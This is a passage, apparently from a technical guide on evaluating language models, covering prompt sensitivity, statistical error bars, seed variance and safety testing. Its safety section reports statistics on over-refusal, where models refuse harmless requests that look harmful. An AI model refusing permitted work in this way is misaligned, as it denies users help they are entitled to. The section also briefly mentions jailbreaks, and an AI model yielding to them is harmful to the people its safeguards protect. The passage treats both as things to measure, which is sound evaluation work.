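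The models range from 70 million to 14 billion weights, and a model 200 times as large should score higher on almost any benchmark, which makes high agreement between rankings easier to reach. But rankings of the same models agreed much less before fine-tuning, so size can't explain the increase. The selection of benchmarks may explain some of it. Zhang and colleagues dropped six candidates because of anomalies during fine-tuning, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve, and rankings might have agreed less on those. They also gave the models no solved examples in the prompt, so before fine-tuning the models had to infer each benchmark's format. A few examples might have closed part of the gap in agreement with far less computing than fine-tuning.

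The results are most useful to someone who plans to adapt a model. A company that will use a model as released still needs its score without fine-tuning, because its users will notice if the model handles their format badly. Zhang and colleagues draw the same distinction. Their method also needs training questions, which many newer benchmarks lack, and some commercial providers make it hard for customers to fine-tune their models. The method doesn't remove the effect of leaked test answers, since a model that has memorized them keeps that advantage after fine-tuning.

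Base models can be ranked with much less compute by measuring their perplexity on the 2025 text before any fine-tuning. This ranking had an average tau of 0.78 with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning. For instruction-tuned models the average was only 0.51, probably because instruction tuning improves a model's benchmark results but makes it worse at predicting ordinary text.

### How far wording moves a score

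*Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis (Sadrieh, 2026), recounts early studies of how prompt templates affect evaluation results. In 2024, Melanie Sclar and colleagues changed only separators, capitalization and spacing, and found gaps of up to 76 accuracy points between formats with the same meaning. The same year, Moran Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks and showed that paraphrasing the instructions changed both the models' scores and their ranking.

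These studies used models that are now old, and later work suggests that the scoring caused part of the effect. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven instruction-tuned models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. They scored most of the benchmarks in two ways. The rigid method compared the probabilities of the listed options or extracted an answer by fixed rules. In the other method, the model wrote its answer and a second model, the judge, decided whether it matched the correct one.

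On ARC Challenge, Gemma 2's accuracy under the rigid method ranged from 25 percent, which is no better than guessing, to 90 percent, depending on the template. With the judge, it averaged 90 percent with a standard deviation of only half a point. The model could clearly answer most of the questions, but the rigid method failed to detect this under some templates.

The rankings became more stable too. The table gives the average rank correlation between templates, with the same models in both columns:

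| Benchmark | Rigid scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 0.96 | 0.96 |

On MATH, the fixed rules already recognized equivalent expressions such as 1/2 and 0.5, and using the judge made almost no difference. This is good evidence for Hua and colleagues' explanation, and it means a developer doesn't always need a judge. On the first three benchmarks, though, the two methods differ in more than strictness, because only the judge saw answers the model had written. The correlations for those three also come from just four models, so one swap can change them a lot.

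In a human check by Hua and colleagues, annotators marked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 27 percent of the questions, and 48 percent of those from GPQA Diamond, the answer was right under some templates and wrong under others. Average accuracy can stay constant if these changes cancel out. The check therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the one Hua and colleagues draw, which is that wording has little effect on whether a model is right.

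Sadrieh measures how often this cancellation occurs. For each question, he takes the gap between the scores under its best and worst templates and averages these gaps over the dataset. He then compares the result with the gap between the dataset's best and worst templates overall:

$$\text{interaction fraction} = 1 - \frac{\text{gap between templates' average scores}}{\text{average gap on single questions}}$$

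If a model answers only the first of two questions correctly with one template and only the second with another, both templates score 50 percent and the fraction is 1. If the same template is best on every question and another is always worst, the fraction is 0. The fraction averaged 54 percent over 11 datasets and four models. It was above 70 percent on two difficult tasks, ANLI and WiC. It fell from 66 percent for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights to 41 percent for one with 8 billion. Some of the fraction may reflect guessing, since a model that can't do a task won't necessarily give the same answer under every wording.

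*Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) also provides evidence against blaming the scoring alone. It examines models that classify images and text as safe or unsafe, and attributes 87 percent of the variance between prompts to paraphrases that asked for the same output format and 13 percent to differences in format.

### Newer models and newer judges

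Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested whether stronger models still have the problem. They altered the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the correct answers. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, under the worst alteration of each kind:

| Model | Typos, spacing and missing words | Symbols or blank lines around the prompt | Paraphrases |
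|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

Paraphrases reduced performance very little for every model except GPT-5, which fits the results of Hua and colleagues. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and its tidy wording may have made some questions easier. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its drop may be larger than users would see with normal settings. Typos still reduced every model's performance substantially, so a developer who tests only with clean templates will overestimate how well the model handles hurried users.

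A single alteration changed the order of the six open models in 63 percent of cases, but many of these changes may be small, since the figure includes cases where only two adjacent models swapped places. Quotation marks and blank lines around the prompt had the largest effect, with a rank correlation between 0.63 and 0.67 when the prompt contained no solved examples.

Some strong models' scores do not change measurably with the prompt. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compares three prompts on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test: one with no added instructions, one that assigns the model an expert role, and one that restricts the answer format. None of the eight models had significantly different scores across the prompts, and the frontier models stayed between 97 and 99 percent. Scores this close to perfect have little room to vary, so the result provides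 less evidence about tasks that are hard for these models.

Replacing rigid rules with a judge also introduces another prompt, the judge's own. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that five wordings of this prompt produced very different rankings of four models on SQuAD v2, a reading test, with an average tau of 0.18. Each ranking used only 100 questions, so models with similar scores could easily have changed places. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that two equivalent prompts led judges to prefer the same answer on only seven or eight of ten questions. That sample is tiny, and Hua's judges had the easier task of checking an answer against a known solution rather than choosing the better of two. Hua's team found nearly the same accuracies with a different judge model, but did not report varying the judge's wording. A developer who uses a judge should try several wordings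 of its prompt and compare a sample of its verdicts with human ones.

### Removing broken templates

Some templates lower a score because they are faulty. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) used human-written templates from a public collection and checked them by hand. They removed templates that didn't work with the current version of a dataset or that turned the task into a different one.

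Sadrieh's thesis, which uses the same collection, adds a third criterion, that the question must be answerable from the prompt. In one template for TREC, a dataset of questions sorted by topic, the model has to say what the question "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" is asking for. The expected answer is "other location", a label from the dataset's list that doesn't appear in the prompt. Every model fails this regardless of ability, so keeping the template would lower all the worst-case scores and make the models look more sensitive to wording than they are. The filter should depend only on the template's text, because removing templates on which a model scored badly would hide the sensitivity the test is meant to measure.

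In both works, the models trained on 48 datasets and were tested on 11 others with unseen tasks, to find out whether training on many wordings makes a model less sensitive to new ones. This training helped somewhat, particularly for small models. For a Llama model with 1 billion weights, using a single template in each training batch and changing it between batches raised the score on the worst template from 0.21 to 0.36. But the gap between the best and worst templates was still 40 to 57 percent of performance across the methods that Sadrieh and Štefánik compared.

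Their score, Rouge-L, measures how much of the reference answer appears in the model's answer in the same order. It can penalize a correct answer in different words, so Hua's objection to rigid scoring applies here too. Sadrieh replies that the usual alternative, ranking listed options by probability, can hide sensitivity, because the right option may stay slightly ahead while the answer the model would write changes completely. Hua and colleagues found that such probabilities can also exaggerate sensitivity, so both methods can bias the result. For a finished model, it makes most sense to score the answers it writes, using rules or a judge that accept equivalent wordings.

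### Mean, maximum and minimum

After testing several templates, the developer has to summarize the scores, and the choice can decide which model wins:

| | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 | Mean | Maximum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 62 | 70 | 55 | 62.3 | 70 | 55 |
| Model B | 66 | 64 | 65 | 65.0 | 66 | 64 |

Model A has the higher maximum, which is the right summary for a company that will test several prompts and use the best one for every request. Model B has the higher mean, which estimates performance with an untuned prompt. B also has the higher minimum, which matters when one bad wording could do real damage. IBM's scores for Granite's customer tasks are maximums across prompts.

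Three templates are a very small sample. B leads A by 4 points on the first template, trails by 6 on the second and leads by 10 on the third. The average lead is 2.7 points, with a standard error of about 4.7, so another three templates could easily put A ahead on average.

The maximum score rises and the minimum falls as the developer tries more templates, so a fair comparison requires testing each model with the same number of templates. A low percentile, such as the score that 90 percent of templates exceed, is more stable than the minimum and measures nearly the same thing.

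The best template may also have scored highest by luck, as the best of several checkpoints can. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) repeatedly ranks prompts on small samples of GSM8K. With samples of 50 problems, the most frequent winner came first only about 40 percent of the time. A developer who wants to report the best template's score should choose the template on one set of questions and report its score on another.

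It is also unfair to search for the best prompt for one model and test its competitors on a default prompt. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) studies embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search and similar tasks. The standard deviation across prompts was typically 2 to 6 percent of the average score, but it reached 30 to 45 percent for some combinations of model and task, where a prompt search could decide the ranking.

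The mean and the worst-template score also lead to different rankings in real results. Sadrieh and Štefánik fine-tuned one version of Llama 3.1 8B with a single template per dataset and another with all the templates for an example in the same batch. Training on all the templates gave a slightly higher mean (0.648 compared with 0.639) but a clearly lower score on the worst template (0.464 compared with 0.519).

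### Limiting the cost

Testing 1,000 questions with 100 templates takes 100,000 answers per model and dataset. A developer who only needs the mean score can use far fewer answers by giving each question a randomly chosen template. Suppose scores vary across templates with a standard deviation of 4 points. If all 1,000 questions use the same template, the choice of template causes an error of about 4 points, which adding more questions doesn't reduce. Spreading the same 1,000 questions over 10 templates reduces this error to $4/\sqrt{10}$, or about 1.3 points, and still takes only 1,000 answers.

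This doesn't show how the templates differ, because each one gets only 100 questions, and a different 100 each time. PromptEval, a method from *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024), estimates the whole distribution from a part of the grid of templates and questions. In its simplest form, it gives each template $t$ a strength $\theta_t$ and each question $q$ a difficulty $\beta_q$, and assumes that

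$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_t-\beta_q)}}$$

The method fits these numbers to the answers the developer has collected and predicts the rest, so a template isn't penalized for happening to get hard questions. On several common benchmarks, each with hundreds of templates, PromptEval estimated the distribution accurately from only as many answers as it takes to test two to four templates in full. In the example above, that would be 2,000 to 4,000 answers instead of 100,000.

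The formula assumes that a strong template helps on every question, but Sadrieh found that the best template often depends on the question. These effects partly cancel in a template's average, so they matter less there than in predicting a single answer. PromptEval is therefore better for estimating the mean or a low percentile than for finding the questions on which a model is unreliable.

A developer comparing many models can save more computing by testing coarsely first. For HELM, Perlitz and colleagues propose using a small test to place each model roughly in the ranking, then giving larger tests to the models near the top, where the exact order matters most. They report that this often cuts computing by a factor of 100 or more. The same idea works wherever models have close scores. For example, testing 20 models on 1,000 questions takes 20,000 answers, but testing all of them on 100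 questions and only the closest four on the other 900 takes 5,600.

The small test should already include several templates. If it used only the third template in the example above, model A would trail by 10 points and might be dropped, even though its score on the second template is the highest in the example.

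## Random seeds and statistical error

The choice of prompt template is one way that chance affects a score. Developers also use random numbers to set a model's starting weights, shuffle its training data and pick tokens when it generates an answer. A seed is the number that fixes a series of such random choices. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* also lists hardware and the evaluation procedure among the sources of variation, so fixing the seed doesn't remove all randomness.

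Each source of chance affects a different claim:

| Source of chance | What could have been different | Claim it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | The random numbers at the start of pretraining | One training recipe is better than another |
| Data order | The sequence in which the model sees its training text | One training recipe is better than another |
| Fine-tuning seed | The order of the fine-tuning examples and any newly added weights | A fine-tuning method improves the base model |
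| Few-shot examples | The solved examples in the prompt | The model does this well with examples in general |
| Sampling seed | The tokens the model draws when it answers | The model succeeds this often on these questions |
| Set of questions | The questions that ended up in the benchmark | The model has this level of skill beyond the benchmark |

A developer can measure how well one model performs by sampling many answers from it, but this doesn't show what a second training run would have produced. To support a claim about a training recipe (the data, design and settings), the developer has to repeat the training.

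### The error of a single score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. For $n$ independent questions with scores $s_i$ and average $\bar s$, the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}$$

When every answer is either right or wrong, the standard error of a mean score $\bar s$ over $n$ questions is almost exactly $\sqrt{\bar s(1-\bar s)/n}$. A model that gets 70 percent of 1,000 questions right has a standard error of 1.45 points. The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about 2.8 points, so it runs from 67.2 to 72.8 percent. The interval doesn't cover errors from leaked questions or a faulty template, which would affect the score however many questions there were.

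The formula is unreliable for small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) accepts it for benchmarks with thousands of questions but finds that such methods usually underestimate the uncertainty dramatically on small ones. The AIME, a mathematics contest often used to test reasoning models, has only 30 problems a year. If a model solves 29 of them, the formula gives an interval from 90 to 103 percent, although no score can exceed 100. The Wilson interval, which always stays between 0 and 100, runs from 83 to 99 percent. For a model that solves half the problems, even the standard formula gives an error of 18 points either way, and each problem is worth 3.3 points. A 5-point improvement on one year's problems is therefore very weak evidence of progress.

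### Related questions and repeated answers

Many benchmarks ask several questions about the same passage. A model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated questions. Miller accounts for this by adding up the deviations within each group $c$ before squaring them:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(s_i-\bar s)\Big)^2}$$

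Correcting for related questions raised the standard error for an Anthropic model from 0.44 to 1.34 on DROP, a reading test with about 9,600 questions on some 590 passages. The test was therefore about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. The effect of the correction varies by benchmark. The standard error became 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which contains the same mathematics problems in several languages, but only 1.10 times as large on RACE-H.

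When a model draws its answers at random, its score also depends on the sampling seed. Suppose the model answers question $i$ correctly with probability $x_i$, and one answer to that question has variance $\sigma_i^2$. With $K$ answers per question,

$$SE^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{K}\right)$$

More answers reduce only the second term. In Miller's example, the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the terms are 1/12 and 1/6. Going from one answer to two removes a third of the total variance, going from one to four removes half, and no number of answers can remove more than two thirds.

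Sampling four answers to each of 1,000 questions reduces the standard error from 1.58 to 1.12 points. Asking 4,000 different questions once each would reduce it to 0.79, so new questions are more useful when a developer can get them. Treating the 4,000 repeated answers as independent is a common mistake that also gives 0.79, which overstates the precision. The developer should average the answers to each question before computing the standard error.

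If the model answers with a single letter, the developer can score the probability it gives the correct letter, which removes the sampling error. Always taking the most probable token also makes the output repeatable, but Miller advises against using this method to reduce variance. In the same example, each question then scores 0 or 1 and the variance is still 1/4. All of it now comes from the questions, so repeated answers can't reduce it. The method can also shift the average score. If the probabilities of the correct answer run evenly from 1/3 to 1 on true-or-false questions, the expected score rises from 67 to 75 percent, although the model has not improved.

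### Comparing two models on the same questions

When two models answer the same questions, the developer should compare them question by question. With $d_i = s_{A,i}-s_{B,i}$ as the difference on question $i$, the standard error of the average difference is

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_i(d_i-\bar d)^2}$$

Suppose model A gets 73 percent of 1,000 questions right and model B gets 70 percent. If the developer treats the scores as unrelated, the standard error of the 3-point difference is 2.0 points and the 95 percent interval runs from −1.0 to 7.0. Suppose also that both models are right or both are wrong on 870 questions, A alone is right on 80, and B alone is right on 50. Comparing the models question by question reduces the standard error to 1.1 points and narrows the interval to between 0.8 and 5.2, so A's lead is statistically significant. The developer can make this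 paired comparison without collecting more answers if it has recorded which questions each model got right.

Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference of $\delta$:

$$n = (z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\;\frac{\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K_A+\sigma_B^2/K_B}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\omega^2$ is the variance across questions of the true difference between the models, and the other two terms are the models' sampling variances. For a 5 percent false-alarm rate and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, the first factor is 7.85. In an example with evenly spread probabilities and a correlation of 0.5 between the models, Miller concludes that pairing reduces the variance by a third and that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. These figures appear to come from an arithmetic slip, because the formulas give a reduction of one half and about 727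 questions.

Both figures are for scores without sampling error. If each model writes one answer per question, a developer needs about 3,600 questions under the same assumptions. With the 164 problems in HumanEval, a developer could reliably detect a difference of about 14 points with one answer per problem, or about 7.5 points with ten.

### How much the training seed changes a score

*Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) trained ten models with 7 billion weights on 210 billion tokens each. The models had different starting weights but saw the same data in the same order. The table gives the standard deviation between seeds, averaged over 21 checkpoints. The sampling error is the published 95 percent interval divided by 1.96. The last column gives the difference in score that two runs of the same recipe would exceed about one time in 20. All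 figures except the number of questions are in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Questions | Deviation between seeds | Sampling error | Gap between identical recipes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.6 |
| MMLU, cloze | 14,042 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.6 |
| MMLU, lettered | 14,042 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 1.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6,511 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 2.4 |
| ARC Challenge | 1,165 | 0.80 | 1.40 | 2.2 |
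| HumanEval | 164 | 1.11 | 2.03 | 3.1 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 100 | 2.15 | 4.23 | 6.0 |

In five of the 14 test setups that Madaan and colleagues studied, including lettered MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, the standard deviation between seeds is larger than the standard error from sampling. They observe that seed variation is generally well below the 95 percent interval, but this compares one standard deviation with almost two standard errors. A developer who compares two training recipes on those five setups and reports only the sampling error will underestimate the uncertainty by 31 to 47 percent, even before adding the effect of data order.

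With only ten runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.8 times the measured one. For HumanEval, the deviation at the last checkpoint was 1.75 points, compared with the average of 1.11. These figures also include some of the fluctuation between neighbouring checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues reduced this fluctuation in their own seed experiment by averaging each run's last few checkpoints before comparing the runs.

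Training runs with similar scores can give very different answers to individual questions. *PolyPythias* (Oskar van der Wal, Pietro Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, changing the starting weights and data order together. At a given size, accuracy was mostly consistent across seeds, but agreement between individual answers, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only about 0.5, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means identical answers. If a model chooses each of four options equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs choose the same option on 62.5 percent of the questions. One model's mistakes may therefore be a poor guide to those of a retrained version, at least for models this small.

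Two of the 50 runs, both of models with 410 million weights, had clearly unusual accuracy, and only these two had spikes in their training loss. A developer who trains once might get such a run and attribute its score to the recipe. A spike in the loss curve would be a warning sign, which is one reason to report the curve with the benchmark scores.

Low variation between seeds doesn't necessarily mean that a benchmark measures something well. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) examined eight seeds of the 410-million-weight model and found the least variation on MMLU, CommonsenseQA and MathQA. Scores near 25 percent vary less than scores near 50 percent for purely mathematical reasons, but the answers on these three tests hardly changed even after correcting for this. A model that gives the same wrong answers with every seed has very stable scores, but the test can't show which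 recipe is better.

### Rare failures

The standard-error formula gives an error of zero when a test finds no failures. It is more useful to ask how high the failure rate could be without showing up. If a model fails at rate $p$, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent gives an upper limit with 95 percent confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

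After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 percent. At that rate, a product that receives a million similar requests a day would fail on 10,000 of them. The developer would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to lower the upper limit to 1 in 10,000. A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6 percent.

The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. A developer who gives a model 30 prompts and draws ten answers to each has 300 answers but only 30 prompts. If the model always fails on certain prompts, a test that finds no failures can only show that such prompts make up less than about 10 percent of the total, and adding prompts helps more than drawing more answers to each. If the model instead fails on a particular prompt one time in 100, ten answers have only about a 10 percent chance of including a failure,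 so the developer needs many more answers to that prompt.

The same calculation applies to training runs. None of the 40 smaller PolyPythias runs was an outlier, but if runs of those sizes are all equally likely to be outliers, the true rate could still be as high as 7 percent.

### Looking repeatedly and keeping the best

At a 5 percent significance level, a test comparing two equally good models has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. If a developer compares them on 20 independent benchmarks, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64 percent. Benchmarks often measure overlapping skills, which usually lowers this figure, but a single significant result among 20 is still weak evidence that one model is better.

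Checking one comparison repeatedly causes the same problem. Suppose a developer tests two models on 200 questions, looks for a significant difference, and adds another 200 if there is none, up to 1,000. Stopping at the first significant result raises the false-alarm rate from 5 to about 14 percent.

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score also overstates its performance. If ten equally good checkpoints have independent errors of the same size, the highest score will on average be 1.5 standard errors too high. With a standard error of 1.45 points, chance alone adds 2.2 points. The bias is smaller when all ten answer the same questions, because an unusually hard set lowers every score and doesn't affect which checkpoint scores highest.

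Random error helps explain the median gap of 3.5 points that Chang and colleagues found between the best and worst checkpoints of a fine-tuning run. Ten equally good checkpoints would show a gap that large on average if each score had a random error of 1.1 points. Scores on a 500-question test would have that much error if, on about 13 percent of the questions, one checkpoint in any pair was right and the other was wrong. The gap is therefore compatible with little real difference between the checkpoints.

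As with prompt templates, the most direct remedy is to choose a checkpoint on one set of questions and report its score on another. The reported score avoids selection bias only if the developer doesn't choose again after seeing it. Splitting 1,000 questions in half raises the standard error of the reported score from 1.45 to 2.05 points. Chang and colleagues use such splits to measure the bias. They choose a checkpoint on one half, compute its gain over the last checkpoint on each half, and average the difference between the two gains over 200 splits, using each half in turn to choose.

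The simplest correction for making many comparisons at once is to divide the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 tests, the level for each falls from 5 percent to 0.25 percent, and a difference must be at least 3.0 standard errors, instead of 1.96, to be significant. To keep the same chance of detecting a real difference, the developer needs almost twice as many questions per test.

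In a sequential test, the developer decides in advance how many times to check the results and sets a stricter threshold for each check. For five equally spaced checks, one common version requires a difference of 2.41 standard errors each time. It uses up to 23 percent more questions than a single test with the same power, but it stops early when the difference is large. During pretraining, a developer can act on a drop only if it persists at the next checkpoint. If the errors are independent, this reduces a 5 percent false-alarm rate to 0.25 percent, but it delays the response to a real problem by one checkpoint interval.

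### When a developer can train only once

Repeating a large pretraining run is usually too expensive. Five seeds for Granite 3.0 8B would have taken more than 4 million GPU-hours. One run is enough for many release decisions, because customers will use that model and the developer can test it directly. The developer can report the model's score with a sampling error, but can't say how much the score would differ if the model were retrained, or how often the recipe produces a bad run. A small lead over another model doesn't show that the new recipe caused it.

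Seed noise from smaller models gives the developer a rough idea of which differences are too small to trust, but the noise can change with scale. *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026), a study of Bayesian deep learning, found that the error of one-run estimates was concentrated at particular training-set sizes. On one dataset, with 500 training examples, a single run typically differed from the average over repeated runs by 40 percent. The study did not use language models, so that figure doesn't carry over to them, but the result is a good reason to measure seed noise at more than one size.

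A compromise is to repeat only the most important comparison. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, tested whether a short warm-up on artificial bracket sequences improves later pretraining. They ran most configurations once and repeated one pair of 3-billion-weight models with three seeds, changing the starting weights and data order together. Going by the timings they give, the four extra runs took about 4,700 GPU-hours. The table shows scores in percentage points:

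| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score without the warm-up | 54.3 | 54.0 | 54.5 |
| Change in average score | +1.9 | +1.9 | +1.7 |
| Change on OpenBookQA | +1.9 | +0.2 | 0.0 |
| Change on BLiMP (grammar) | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.9 |

With three runs, a 95 percent interval extends 4.3 standard errors in each direction instead of 1.96. Even so, the interval for the average gain is clearly positive, at roughly 1.5 to 2.1 points. For BLiMP, the interval runs from about −1.3 to 1.8, so the effect could be positive or negative. A developer who had trained only with the first seed would have reported a 1.9-point gain on OpenBookQA that nearly disappeared with the other two seeds.

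The repeated pair had shown the largest gain at its size, so selection may have inflated the first result. Selection didn't affect the two new seeds, and their gains of 1.9 and 1.7 are convincing evidence of a gain for this model size and data mixture. The single runs with other mixtures support less precise claims. For example, the 0.3-point gain for a 500-million-weight model trained on web text could easily be due to its seed.

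## Testing for harmful output

A test for harmful output needs a set of requests, the model's answers, a judge that labels each answer, and a rate calculated from the labels. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical test, SORRY-Bench, which has 440 unsafe requests, ten in each of 44 categories that include insults, terrorism and unqualified medical advice. A second language model decides whether each answer gives substantial help with the request, and the score is the share of requests the model fulfils. One answer changes a category's score by 10 percentage points, so the benchmark is much better at measuring the overall rate than at finding weak categories.

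AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, works in a similar way but serves as a public standard for comparing systems. MLCommons keeps the official test requests secret so that developers can't train on them. It grades each system on a five-step scale, mostly by comparing its share of harmful answers with that of reference models. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) takes its definition of safety from an MLCommons list of harms and cautions that addressing the risks of biological weapons and cyberattacks probably requires additional work. Developers usually test models' capabilities in those two areas separately.

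### Attack success rate and over-refusal

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests to which the model gives a harmful answer. Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. A program that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so a developer needs both rates. Suppose a product receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the developer can choose between two models:

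| | Attack success rate | Over-refusal rate | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 30% | 20 | 299,700 |
| Model B | 5% | 3% | 50 | 29,970 |

Model B gives 30 more harmful answers and refuses about 270,000 fewer harmless requests. Which model is better depends on how much damage those 30 answers can do. Over-refusal is usually lower in real use than in tests, because benchmarks such as XSTest and OR-Bench deliberately use harmless requests that look harmful.

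Models that refuse more harmful requests often refuse more harmless ones too. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave a small OLMo 2 model the same preference training several times, changing only the order of the examples. One copy refused 91.2 percent of the harmful requests in StrongREJECT and 37.3 percent of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard-1K. Another refused 88.3 percent of the harmful requests and 29.7 percent of the harmless ones.

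Many studies count every answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, which overstates the harm because a model can comply with a request for hate speech by writing something mild. Fraser and colleagues also measured how toxic the compliant answers were. As they fine-tuned a Llama model for longer, it fulfilled more unsafe requests, but the average toxicity of its hate-speech answers changed little. For a Mistral model, both the average and the maximum toxicity rose.

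### How wrong the judge can be

Searching for phrases from a list is the least compute-intensive way to detect refusals. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, count an answer as a refusal if one of ten phrases, such as "I cannot", appears in its first 300 characters. This method misclassifies an answer that apologizes and then complies. They checked the method against WildGuard, a language model trained to recognize refusals, and the two agreed on 97 to 99 percent of answers.

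Two automatic judges can agree and both be wrong, so their labels have to be compared with people's. Chang, Kuo and colleagues did this for WildGuard. Two of them labeled 1,200 answers without knowing which model had written each one, and settled their disagreements before seeing WildGuard's labels. They deliberately included many answers on which WildGuard and another automatic judge disagreed, then weighted the results to correct for this. WildGuard's accuracy was 88 percent with the weighting and 76 percent without it.

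Accuracy can look high because one label is common. If a model refuses 95 percent of requests, a judge that labels every response a refusal is right 95 percent of the time. WildGuard's Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.52, while the two human annotators reached 0.77 with each other before discussing their disagreements. Human labels aren't perfect either. In a later round of 400 answers, the annotators disagreed 28 times on whether an answer was a refusal or harmless compliance, and the same annotator chose "refusal" in 27 of those cases.

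The judge did worst on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusal training. In that later round, which covered only such prompts, the human labels put the share of answers that weren't refusals at 29.7 percent, while WildGuard put it at 54.9 percent. If $p$ is the true rate, $r$ the share of non-refusals that the judge recognizes, and $f$ the share of refusals that it mistakes for compliance, then the judge reports

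$$q = rp + f(1-p)$$

WildGuard recognized 97.7 percent of non-refusals, and the published figures imply that it mistook about 37 percent of refusals for compliance. Putting these values into the formula gives 54.9 percent. A developer who knows $r$ and $f$ can estimate the true rate as

$$p = \frac{q-f}{r-f}$$

If the judge's error rates are the same for every model, the measured differences between models shrink but their order stays the same. With these error rates, a true gap of 10 points would show up as about 6. If the judge makes more errors on one model's style of refusing, the order can change. WildGuard's accuracy ranged from 78 to 95 percent across the 15 models in the larger audit, but the estimates for each model were too uncertain to show whether its accuracy really differed between them.

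False alarms matter most when harmful answers are rare. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 0.1 percent of requests and the judge catches all of these but also flags 1 percent of acceptable answers. Ten of every eleven flagged answers will then be false alarms. People can read all the flagged answers and remove the false alarms. To find harmful answers the judge missed, they also have to read a sample of the answers it didn't flag.

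### Different answers to the same request

A model may refuse a request once and comply the next time. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures (the temperature controls how randomly the model picks tokens). A judge labeled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. For 18 to 28 percent of the requests, depending on the model, the 20 answers did not all get the same label.

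Some of that variation comes from changing the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the label changed between seeds for 13 to 24 percent of requests. At 0, where the model always takes the most probable token, it still changed for 5 to 12 percent, which Larsen attributes to small numerical differences on the GPUs and to inconsistent judging. For Llama 3.1 8B, 32 percent of requests received more than one label with one judge and 27 percent with another.

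Answers to requests for copyrighted text were by far the least consistent. For 89 percent of these requests, fewer than 16 of the 20 answers had the same label. The model may not have consistently treated reproducing such text as harmful. A benchmark with many copyright requests could therefore make a model's safety look less stable than it is on other subjects.

Larsen recommends sampling more answers at higher temperatures, and treats the most common label as the correct one. By that measure, a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B was right 98.7 percent of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3 percent at temperature 1. But if a model complies in 2 of 20 attempts, the most common label is still "refusal", which hides the 10 percent compliance rate. A developer should report that rate, since some users will ask the same question many times, and should test at the temperature the product will use.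 A high temperature can lower the rate of harmful answers because more of the answers make no sense.

### Base models and filtered training data

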